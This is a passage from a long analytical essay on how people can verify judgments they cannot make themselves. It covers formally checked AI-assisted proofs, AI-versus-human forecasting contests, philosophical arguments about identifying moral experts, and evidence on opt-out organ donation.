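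People can certify an answer they could not have produced. Finding the map meant picking it out from an enormous number of maps, nearly all of which fail, but checking it only means applying familiar rules to one map. The check works the same way wherever the map came from, so nobody had to trust Fable or Alpöge. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz report verifying the map with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their entry is dated the day after the announcement.

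An explanation of the counterexample came slightly later. In Tao's account, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two polynomials in a pair have no common root, and a suitable rule fixes their sizes, a small change in the cubic determines the small change in the pair that caused it. Multiplication can then be undone near each point but not overall. By September, van den Essen, who had written a book on the conjecture a quarter of a century earlier, had shown a simpler way someone could have found the counterexample, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

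The verdict covers only what the map refutes. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and remains open in two.

### Seventeen million lines

A counterexample can be short because a single exception refutes a general claim, while proving such a claim often takes many pages. In November 2026 Alpöge, again working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

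The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not merely a similar one.
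4. The proof is valid and doesn't depend on a bug in the checker.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the formal statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Human judgment was needed only to read the statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

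KIberblick adds that nobody had yet understood the proof. As with the 223-move chess win, the reason to believe the result is the method used to check it. Mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true will have to wait for someone to extract the ideas from the proof.

On the same day, Torres reports, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. It was far shorter and written for people to read, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Readers of such a draft have to judge whether each step follows, and a plausible but faulty step can be easier to write than to detect. Whether a long proof can be checked depends more on having a fixed rule for every step than on its length.

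Mathematicians also resort to panels when they lack such rules. For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees graded AI systems' solutions to ten research problems that people had solved without publishing their solutions. The referees did not know which system had written each solution.

### Forecasts that have come due

A forecast has a definite outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. If someone puts the chance of an event at 70% and it doesn't happen, the 70% may still have been right. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. One such rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 90% to look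 more confident will average 0.25.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Its spring 2026 contest compared a team of ten bots with the professionals on 99 questions about events such as company filings and car deliveries. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so lucky guesses on these 99 could not affect which bots were chosen.

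*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, has the latest results. The Pros led the bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to luck. They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every bot.

The contests are too small to show which side is now better. If scores varied as much between questions as they did in the spring, it would take nearly 20,000 questions for a lead of 0.26 points to reach two standard errors. The verdict also depends on the measure. In the spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, a clear victory by that count, but the teams finished almost level on points because many of the bots' wins were larger.

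A separate comparison is still disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench's questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, no system can have seen the answers in training. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions.

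Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, rejected the result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though they normally predict better when they work in teams and update over time. It also said it would have chosen different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the 2024 baseline is fair, and the institute had listed the same problem among its own caveats. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large leads in Metaculus contests, but those leads had nearly disappeared by the two contests of 2026.

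The two organizations argued about the test after seeing the result, when each had a reason to prefer one design. Buzzard avoided this by publishing his four tests before there was a proof to defend. If both sides agree on a test beforehand, neither can choose it based on its outcome, though the test may still be a bad one.

Good Judgment's other complaint was that AI systems could copy market forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The systems can see that price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 did worse than the price they were given. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it, including the superforecasters' median forecast. A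 system could therefore earn a high score on these questions by repeating the market price.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Some results favor AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, on August 20. But a lead partway through one contest with many entrants is partly due to luck, and bots still show no advantage in the team contests.

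### Trusting a judge where nobody can check

Many of the questions people most want answered will never have a known answer, such as how much crime a city would have had under another policy. The usual approach is to test a judge on cases with known answers, then trust it on the rest. People treat human experts the same way. Medical students have to pass exams with known answers before they diagnose patients whose illness has not been identified.

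This assumes that the judge is about as accurate on the uncheckable cases as on the checkable ones. Suppose that 20% of cases can be checked and the judge is right on 95% of those. Its accuracy over all cases could be anywhere from 19%, if it is wrong on all the uncheckable cases, to 99%, if it is right on all of them. Testing more of the checkable cases would make the 95% estimate more precise but would hardly narrow that range.

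There is often reason to expect checkable cases to differ from the rest, because they tend to have clear questions and early answers, and developers can train a model on them directly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

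Causal questions are even harder to check. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the victory did any harm, and nobody can rerun the election. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then see how well a model predicts the effect of that change. To apply the result to real policy, they must also assume that the drop in a model's accuracy from ordinary to causal questions is about as large in the real world as in the game.

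Skill can also fail to carry over to an unusual subject. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander says these forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year.

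An evaluator can partly test whether accuracy on checkable cases carries over to uncheckable ones by ranking the checkable cases by how closely they resemble the uncheckable ones and seeing whether accuracy falls. If a model is right on 95% of questions that resolve within a month, 90% within six months and 80% within two years, the evaluator shouldn't expect 95% on questions about the next twenty years. The evaluator can also record the model's answers now on cases that will become checkable later. For instance, a chess engine's verdicts on eight-piece endings could be graded as new tables of solved positions appear. Neither test covers cases that can never be checked, but failing either one is a good reason not to trust the model on them.

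### Six questions for a new field

Suppose a company says that its program judges which bridges need repair better than human inspectors do. The six questions would apply like this:

1. Is the verdict independent of both sides? Engineers could cut into the concrete and measure the corrosion without knowing what the program or the inspector had decided.
2. Did both sides accept it beforehand? They should write down how much corrosion counts as serious, and how they will choose the bridges to open, before anyone measures anything.
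3. Does it cover the disputed cases? If engineers open only the bridges that inspectors flagged, they will never find damage that the program alone detected. They also need to open some bridges that only the program flagged and a few that neither did.
4. Does it arrive in time? Waiting for bridges to fail could take decades and cost lives, while engineers can measure corrosion this year.
5. Can it be gamed? A program that flagged every old bridge would find most of the corrosion. Letting each side flag the same number of bridges would prevent this.
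6. Does it define success or only indicate it? Corrosion indicates that a bridge needs repair, but the decision also depends on how many people use the bridge, what the work costs and how much risk the public will accept. The measurements can show who was right about the corrosion and still leave people disagreeing about which bridges to repair.

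## Whether moral judgment has an independent check

Engineers can measure the corrosion in a bridge without knowing what the inspector or the program decided. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could provide a similar independent check in a dispute about right and wrong. Their debate grows out of the more general problem of how someone who knows little about a subject can tell who knows a lot.

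### How a novice can recognize an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and cannot judge the question alone. An expert, for Goldman, has far more true beliefs about the subject than most people, and the skill to answer new questions about it. The novice could look at five kinds of evidence, and four of them have serious weaknesses:

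- **The experts' arguments.** The novice usually can't check the premises. One expert may have an answer to every objection, but so may a practiced debater.
- **Credentials.** These are only as good as the people who award them.
- **Interests.** Goldman cites a review of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But a whole field can share a bias.
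- **The number of other experts who agree.** Followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's opinion.

Goldman uses probability to show when agreement between experts does count as evidence. Suppose the novice gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and the first expert is four times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. That expert's support raises the novice's confidence to 80%. If a second expert would repeat the first one's view 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the second opinion leaves that confidence at 80%. If the second would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 30% when it is false, confidence rises to about 92%.

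The best evidence is a track record. Goldman argues that a novice can check one because a question that requires special knowledge at first can become easy to answer later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about such predictions, a novice can infer that the astronomer knows something other people don't. The novice can then extend some trust to people the astronomer trains or recommends.

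Some fields offer outsiders no such test but are connected to a field that does. Most people can't assess particle physics, to use Nguyen's example in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on the physicists. Nguyen calls a field with neither a test nor such a connection a "cognitive island". Only people who already have some expertise in such a field can recognize expertise in others, and Nguyen thinks morality is one of the most likely examples.

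### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need a moral expert can never identify one. In Nguyen's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. To recognize a moral expert, a person must be able to tell correct moral advice from incorrect advice, or good moral reasons from bad ones.
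3. People who are not moral experts can't do this, and there is no test whose result they could read instead.
4. Moral experts can do it, but they don't need another expert's advice.
5. Therefore, nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

Cholbi later argued in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that moral expertise partly consists in knowing the correct or best moral theory. That would make the problem harder, since philosophers disagree about which theory that is.

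Nguyen objects that the argument divides people into complete novices and experts who need no help, when nearly everyone is somewhere in between. Someone with generally good moral judgment may know they tend to miss racial insults and ask a friend who notices them. The argument therefore shows only that a complete moral novice can't identify an expert.

### McGrath's argument from disagreement

Sarah McGrath's 2008 argument doesn't depend on that division. It starts from ordinary cases. Two friends remember different departure times for a train, and neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to be wrong. McGrath concludes that neither of them knows when it leaves. Combining the accounts in Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, and Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, the argument about morality is:

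1. Suppose Ann believes something that Ben denies. If Ann has no more reason to think that Ben is mistaken than that she is, she doesn't know it. (Her original grounds for the belief don't count as such a reason.)
2. On contested moral questions, such as the death penalty, abortion and eating meat, many people deny what Ann believes.
3. Ann would have a reason to think they are mistaken if nearly everyone agreed with her, or if the experts did.
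4. On these questions, there is no such consensus.
5. To identify the experts, Ann would need an independent check that is not itself seriously disputed, and morality has none.
6. Therefore, Ann's beliefs about contested moral questions are not knowledge.

Weather forecasting illustrates the fifth premise. Two forecasters may hold different theories, but anyone can go outside and see whose prediction was right. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath contrasts the forecasters with Peter Singer, who judges actions by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. Singer and Korsgaard reach different answers, and someone who wants to know which of them is more reliable has to use moral judgment to decide.

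King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that the argument's key premise is unsupported and probably false. For one thing, Ann could have reasons that premise 3 leaves out. According to *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, King and McGrath agree that opponents of slavery such as William Wilberforce could reasonably think they were better placed to judge it than its supporters were. If only one side profits from a practice, for example, an outsider has some reason to trust the other side more. The argument is strongest where neither side clearly has such an advantage.

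### Missing facts and missing confirmation

Two claims are easy to confuse. One is that there are no moral facts, so nobody can be right or wrong about them. The other is that moral facts exist, but people have no independent way to confirm who is right about them.

McGrath's argument depends only on the claim about confirmation. The chess ending of two bishops against a knight was already a win in 1972, but no one could yet prove who was right about it. Moral questions could likewise have correct answers that some people reliably find but nobody can verify. Lackey points out that such experts would be useless to other people because nobody could identify them.

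McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that a person can in principle learn them from someone else. Other philosophers go further and compare moral knowledge to sight. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes the view that people with a working moral sense can see that causing pain is bad, much as they can tell blue from red. McGrath objects that even if this is true, there is "no analogue to an eye exam" to show whose moral sense is faulty. Other philosophers hold that human judgment makes moral claims true, but if an individual can still judge wrongly on their view, the question of who judges best remains.

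People find something odd about relying on moral experts. A driver is sensible to turn left when his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to. But a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat seems strange if he calls it wrong only because his wife says so. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath treats this contrast as a puzzle for people who believe in moral facts. If moral facts exist, some people should be better at finding them, and relying on those people should seem normal.

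Moral deference might seem odd because there are no moral facts, but *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation. It is also odd for a mathematician to defer to an equally good mathematician. If people can't tell who has better moral judgment, they may treat one another as equals and so find deference odd, even if some of them do judge better.

### Following an adviser's reasons

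People usually ask for reasons before accepting moral advice, and a person who follows the reasons can sometimes see that the advice is right. Nguyen describes an adviser whose arguments repeatedly persuade a student to give up considered views, which then look naive. This history gives the student grounds for thinking that the adviser judges better, even though the student assessed every argument personally. McGrath likewise suggests that if one friend usually comes around to the other's view after reflection, the first has some reason to trust the second where they still disagree.

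This gives a person private grounds for trust, but the grounds are only as good as that person's own judgment. Suppose people rate advisers by how often they agree with them on yes-or-no moral questions, and that everyone's errors are independent:

| Accuracy of the person choosing | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
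| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

The person who is right 70% of the time prefers the better adviser, while the person who is right 40% of the time prefers the worse one. A judge has to be right more than half the time to pick the better adviser, just as the chess engine Crafty had to be to rank the champions correctly. People have no independent way to check whether they are right that often about contested moral questions.

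Nguyen calls the danger a runaway echo chamber. A racist chooses racist advisers, and their agreement makes the racist more confident, even if none of them is lazy or dishonest. Private grounds also can't settle a public dispute, because people with opposed moral views will choose different experts. Readers could also check the Jacobian counterexample by following its steps, but they all accepted the same rules of arithmetic.

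### Agreed cases and contested ones

Almost everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong. An evaluator could test advisers on many cases like this and trust the ones who do well. The test would screen out advisers with very bad judgment. It could also help someone with a known blind spot choose a friend who judges well elsewhere and has no obvious reason to share that blind spot.

Testing a judge on agreed cases does much less to settle contested questions, because people on both sides usually pass. Suppose two advisers each judge 98% of the agreed cases correctly but give opposite answers to every contested yes-or-no question. Exactly one of them is right each time, so their average accuracy on the contested questions is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This is a sharper form of the general problem of extending trust from cases people can check to cases they can't.

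The agreed answers are also only a consensus, which can be wrong, so an adviser will lose marks for avoiding a moral mistake that everyone else makes.

### What logic and mathematics have that ethics lacks

Nobody can show that the basic rules of logic are reliable without using some of those rules. If knowledge always required an outside check, people would know nothing about logic or mathematics either. Cosker-Rowland discusses a related objection to McGrath by Jason Decker and Daniel Groll. They argue, using two examples, that her premises would also rule out knowledge that people clearly have.

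One example is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that the contestant should switch. The first choice is wrong two times out of three, and in those cases switching wins the car. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to disagree. Decker and Groll say that vos Savant knew the answer all along, though McGrath's argument implies that she didn't.

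The controversy faded only after vos Savant and the magazine gathered the results of about 1,000 school experiments. A class that plays 300 rounds and always switches should win about 200 times, but it would win only about 150 times if the two remaining doors were equally likely to hide the car. That gap is nearly six standard errors, so the pupils could settle the dispute without following the argument for switching.

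The other example is the age of the earth. Some pastors who believe the earth is less than 10,000 years old say that God planted the fossils to make it look older, so the fossils can't serve as a neutral check. Cosker-Rowland replies that, other things being equal, people should prefer the explanation that requires fewer kinds of things, and the pastors' account adds a supernatural being. This principle has very wide support, and no believer in a young earth rejects it, as far as Cosker-Rowland can tell. McGrath can therefore accept that people know the earth is old without giving up her conclusion about morality.

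Logic also lacks an outside check at its foundations, so the lack of one doesn't by itself rule out moral knowledge. But the comparison doesn't help anyone identify the people who have that knowledge. Mathematicians agree closely enough about which steps are valid that a computer can check a proof of 17 million lines, while moral philosophers still dispute their starting principles. Philosophy in general is more like ethics in this respect, which is a reason to doubt that people can easily identify philosophical experts.

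### Facts inside moral judgments

Many moral judgments depend on facts that people can check. For example, "Keeping hens in small cages is wrong because it makes them suffer" combines a factual claim, that the cages make hens suffer, with a moral claim, that this suffering makes the practice wrong. Researchers can investigate the factual claim without settling the moral one.

McGrath distinguishes impure from pure moral deference. Students who accept a history professor's view of which Nazi was morally the worst defer impurely, because they are relying on the professor's knowledge of what each one did. In pure moral deference, one person accepts another's moral view even though both have the same factual information.

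An evaluator can therefore test part of a moral judge's work, perhaps a large part if many moral disputes come from factual mistakes. But correcting a fact only removes one reason for a conclusion. If hens did not suffer in the cages, keeping them there might still be wrong for another reason. When two people agree on all the relevant facts and still disagree about what is right, checking facts can't settle the disagreement. McGrath does allow that facts can sometimes give indirect feedback on moral questions, since unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice. McGrath also regards the contrast between morality and other fields as a matter of degree.

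### Singer's case for moral experts

Peter Singer defended the idea of moral expertise in *Moral experts* (1972). Pierson and Gibert quote five criteria he proposed for identifying moral experts. Such experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories, are well informed about the relevant facts, and have time to think. The list is plausible because fallacies, ignorance and haste all cause mistakes. An outsider can also check most of the criteria without taking a side on a contested moral question.

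McGrath answers that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet Singer's criteria. Philosophy professors meet them far more fully and still contradict one another, so some of the professors must be wrong. The criteria describe how a person prepares to judge, so they are like a medical student's training with no patient outcomes to check it against. Meeting them may make good judgment more likely, but it doesn't show how much more likely, or which of two well-prepared philosophers is right.

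*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. This is weak evidence that such expertise exists, because the respondents' own expertise is in question.

Ethicists' behavior doesn't settle the matter either. Pierson and Gibert mention research in which ethicists were more likely than other people to believe one should give to charity, but did not give more. McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke, whose habit is no reason to doubt their medical knowledge.

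Researchers don't need to know the right answers to moral questions to test whether philosophers judge them consistently. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral scenarios in different orders. In one scenario, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, someone pushes a person into the trolley's path to save five. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and specialists in ethics did no better. The order even affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, encouraging participants to reflect did not reduce the effect.

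The order of two scenarios has no bearing on what is right, so if the order changes people's judgments, some of those judgments are wrong. Suppose 70% of one group calls an action permissible, but only 50% of a similar group does after seeing the scenarios in the opposite order. The second group made more mistakes if the action is permissible, and the first group did if it isn't. Either way, the groups' error rates differ by 20 percentage points, and researchers can know this without knowing which group did worse.

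These results count against the idea that philosophical training makes moral judgments steadier, at least for scenarios like these. Philosophers could still do better on practical questions where they have time to gather facts and hear objections. Passing the test would not show that a group has good moral judgment, because people can be consistently wrong. For example, someone who condemned every illegal act and approved of every legal one would show no effect of order.

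## Testing candidate moral counterparts of game results and patient outcomes

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments could show that some philosophers had judged wrongly, but not which ones. Settling a moral dispute requires a result that favors one side. People have proposed using effects on well-being, the later opinion of those affected, experiments in living, rulings by higher courts or expert panels, agreement after reflection, and consistency.

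We can test all the candidates on one dispute, which is whether hospitals may take organs from dead people who never said whether they wanted to donate. Under an *opt-in* system, people become donors by signing up. Under an *opt-out* system, the law presumes that adults are willing unless they have refused. England switched to opt-out in May 2020 and the Netherlands in July, though families in both countries still have a say. Supporters expected more transplants and pointed out that most people favor donation. Opponents answered that people who have said nothing have not agreed to donate.

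### Effects on well-being

Utilitarians make the best case for well-being. Liberty Fund's *Mill's Utilitarianism* quotes John Stuart Mill's view that happiness is the only end of human action and that promoting it is the test of all conduct. If Mill was right, well-being defines moral success much as checkmate defines success in chess, and moral disputes are difficult measurement problems.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in, in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*. They took the change in donor numbers after each switch and subtracted the change over the same years in countries that had not switched. If donors rose by 3 per million people in the countries that switched and by 2 per million in the others, the estimated effect would be 1 per million.

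The switch to opt-out was followed by 1.21 more deceased donors per million people each year, a 7% increase that chance could easily explain. Living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, a drop that chance is less likely to explain. In follow-up surveys and experiments, people under opt-out were more inclined to think that there were already enough organs, which may be why fewer offered one while alive. A deceased donor supplies 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average, so the switch gained about two kidneys per million people and lost more than four. But deceased donors also supply hearts and lungs. Only six countries switched, three of them during the pandemic, and the estimated change in all donors together ranges from a loss of 8.4 per million to a gain of 1.6.

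The wrong measure can make the law look better than it is. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the Netherlands switched to an opt-out system, at most 48% of the families whom doctors approached agreed to donation, compared with 56% in 2025. But the new system asked every adult to register a choice, and doctors often stopped approaching the families of people who had registered a refusal. Among all potential donors, consent rose only from 33.8% in 2017–2019 to 35.8% in 2022–2025, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper's table of rates swaps the two periods.) In England, consent among all potential donors fell from 37.0% to 35.6%.

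The law may not have caused that fall either, since public opinion of the National Health Service worsened sharply over the same years. Spain had 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022 under a law similar to England's, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*. England had about 21 in 2025, so hospitals and public trust probably matter more than the wording of the law.

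Data from more countries and more years could settle how many transplants result from opt-out, but that would decide the moral dispute only for people who accept that welfare is what matters. *An Ethical Defense of a Mandated Choice Consent Procedure* grants that a utilitarian may count opt-out as a success, but rejects it for failing to respect autonomy. It proposes mandated choice instead, which would require everyone to state a decision. Someone who agrees could learn that opt-out produces 500 extra transplants a year and still oppose it without being wrong about any fact.

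### Counting mistakes in both directions

Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, tries to answer this objection without appealing to welfare. Under opt-out, doctors will remove organs from some people who did not want to donate, while under opt-in they leave organs in people who did. Gill argues that the first mistake is no worse than the second and that opt-out leads to fewer mistakes overall, so opt-out is the better policy.

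The claim about numbers can be checked, at least roughly. Williams and Manson (2022), in *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’*, report that before England's switch about 80% of people supported organ donation and 65% said they were willing to donate, but only 39% had registered. By January 2026, according to Jansen and colleagues, 4% had opted out. Suppose that hospitals simply followed the register, that everyone on it meant what they had recorded, and that anyone not willing to donate was against it:

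| Adults who want to donate | Mistakes under opt-in (willing but not registered) | Mistakes under opt-out (unwilling but not opted out) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in 100 | 41 | 16 |
| 65 in 100 | 26 | 31 |

Under Gill's rule, opt-out is clearly better if 80% of people want to donate and slightly worse if 65% do. A careful survey could settle which figure is closer, and how many of the rest object or have no view. Williams and Manson add that many people want to donate some organs but not others. A simple count of willing and unwilling people would miss, for example, that a tenth of registered British donors exclude their corneas.

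No survey can show that the two mistakes are equally bad. Even if 80% want to donate, anyone who thinks a mistaken removal is more than about two and a half times as bad as a mistaken burial should prefer opt-in. *What is presumed when we presume consent?* (Pierscionek, 2008) offers one reason to treat removal as worse, which is that actions based on a presumption should be reversible, and removing an organ is not. But burying a willing donor's organs is also irreversible, so this reason applies to both mistakes.

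### Later endorsement and regret

Another approach is to ask the people affected whether they are glad of the decision. They know more about its results than anyone did beforehand, and people often sensibly rely on this kind of evidence. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between writing a paper and going to a movie. She realizes that she will be glad tomorrow if she works on the paper, and this helps her see that she should.

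Living kidney donors are a good test case because they gave up something serious for someone else, and researchers have followed them for years. Holscher, Leanza and colleagues (2018), in *Anxiety, depression, and regret of donation in living kidney donors*, found that 16 of 749 American donors, or 2.1%, regretted donating. The review *Living Kidney Donation* cites regret rates from under 1% in a Swedish study to 24% in a German one. *Adaptive Personality Traits and Psychosocial Correlates among Living Kidney Donors* reports that the German figure includes people with only slight regret, and that 41% of the donors sent that survey did not return it.

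Some of the variation in regret rates comes from how studies define regret. Holscher and colleagues counted donors as regretful if they said they would probably or definitely not donate again. In *Long-term psychosocial and socioeconomic outcomes after living kidney donation* (2026), Discălicău, Baston and colleagues asked 136 Romanian donors separately about regret and about donating again. None reported regret, but 14 (10.3%) said they would not donate again, including six of the 18 whose kidney function had fallen furthest. Their regret rate is therefore 0% or 10.3%, depending on the definition.

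Better questionnaires could fix that. A harder problem is that a decision can change the person who later judges it. Harman describes parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child hear. If they decline, the child will probably grow up to value a life and friendships shaped by deafness, and the parents will be glad they declined. If they accept, they will probably be glad they accepted. If they reason that they should do what they will later be glad they did, they can conclude both that they should decline and that they should accept, and at least one of those conclusions must be wrong.

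Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard disagrees with Harman about whether it is worse to be deaf, but they agree that being glad of a choice later does not by itself show that it was right. Howard proposes comparing the attitudes a person would have in every relevant future. A son with sound legs would hardly wish that his father had broken them. This helps, but only one of the futures ever happens, so the attitudes in the others have to be guessed, just as researchers have to guess what defendants would have done if a judge had released them.

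The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people this deeply *transformative*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes learning what an experience is like from being changed by it. Tasting durian for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like, which nobody could have explained to them. Becoming a parent also teaches a person what it is like, and it can change what they care about most. Paul (2019) uses the example of an invitation to become a vampire. Even if every vampire were glad to have accepted, a human would not know whether the vampires had discovered something good or had just acquired a vampire's tastes.

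Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman can still decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others say about its value. She also discusses the objection that parents may only be reporting that they are glad their particular children exist.

Smaller changes raise a similar difficulty. People often adapt to a disability or illness by changing their habits and hopes, and then rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. *Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that leads the bowel out through the abdomen into a bag. The 100 whose colostomies had since been reversed rated life with one much lower than current patients did. *Systematic review of health state utility values* puts the gap at 0.20 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. On the method used, that is like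 former patients being willing to give up two more years out of ten than current patients would to be rid of the condition.

Both the current and former patients had lived with a colostomy, so experience alone doesn't show whose rating to use. The former patients may remember it as worse than it was, or the current ones may have lowered their standards. Welfare counts rely on ratings like these, so they have the same problem. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses whether to judge policies by what people would choose or by how they feel while living with the results. Choosing between these two standards is partly a moral decision.

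In the organ dispute, the people whose consent is at issue are dead and can neither endorse nor regret what happened, so researchers can ask only their relatives. In *Decision making on organ donation*, nearly all the Dutch relatives interviewed said they did not regret their decision, but half of the families who had refused no longer stood by it. Even a clear answer from relatives would not establish what the dead person would have wanted, only what the family thinks.

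### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of living, so that others could see which were worthwhile. *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) develops this idea into an account of how experience can test a view about what is good. Its main example is Mill himself, whose father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount.

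At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realized he would not and became deeply depressed. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he later held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. On Anderson's account, the crisis counted against Bentham's theory because the theory neither made sense of it nor helped Mill recover, while Mill's new view did both.

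This is the most promising reply to the charge that experience cannot bear on questions of value. People do give up ideals after trying to live by them, and sometimes they can explain what the ideal left out. But a follower of Bentham could say that Mill was exhausted, and that Wordsworth simply gave him more pleasure. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes that the test is first-personal. The person who runs the experiment also decides what it showed. Another limit is that the experiment tests views about what makes a life go well, and a person can live happily while wronging others.

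A whole country can try out a rule in a similar way, as England did with opt-out organ donation. After donor numbers fell, a government working group reviewed the law. Jansen and colleagues report that the group found no reliable evidence that opt-out laws alone raise consent, and advised staff not to bring up the law with grieving families. The group still concluded that the law was positive and needed no amendment, partly because it signaled support for donation. An opponent could read the same record as a failure, because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what would count as one.

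### Appeals and panels

An evaluator could treat reversal on appeal as a sign that the first judge was wrong. Higher courts regularly overrule lower ones, and an appeal has advantages over a first judgment because several judges hear arguments from both sides, have time to think, and publish their reasons.

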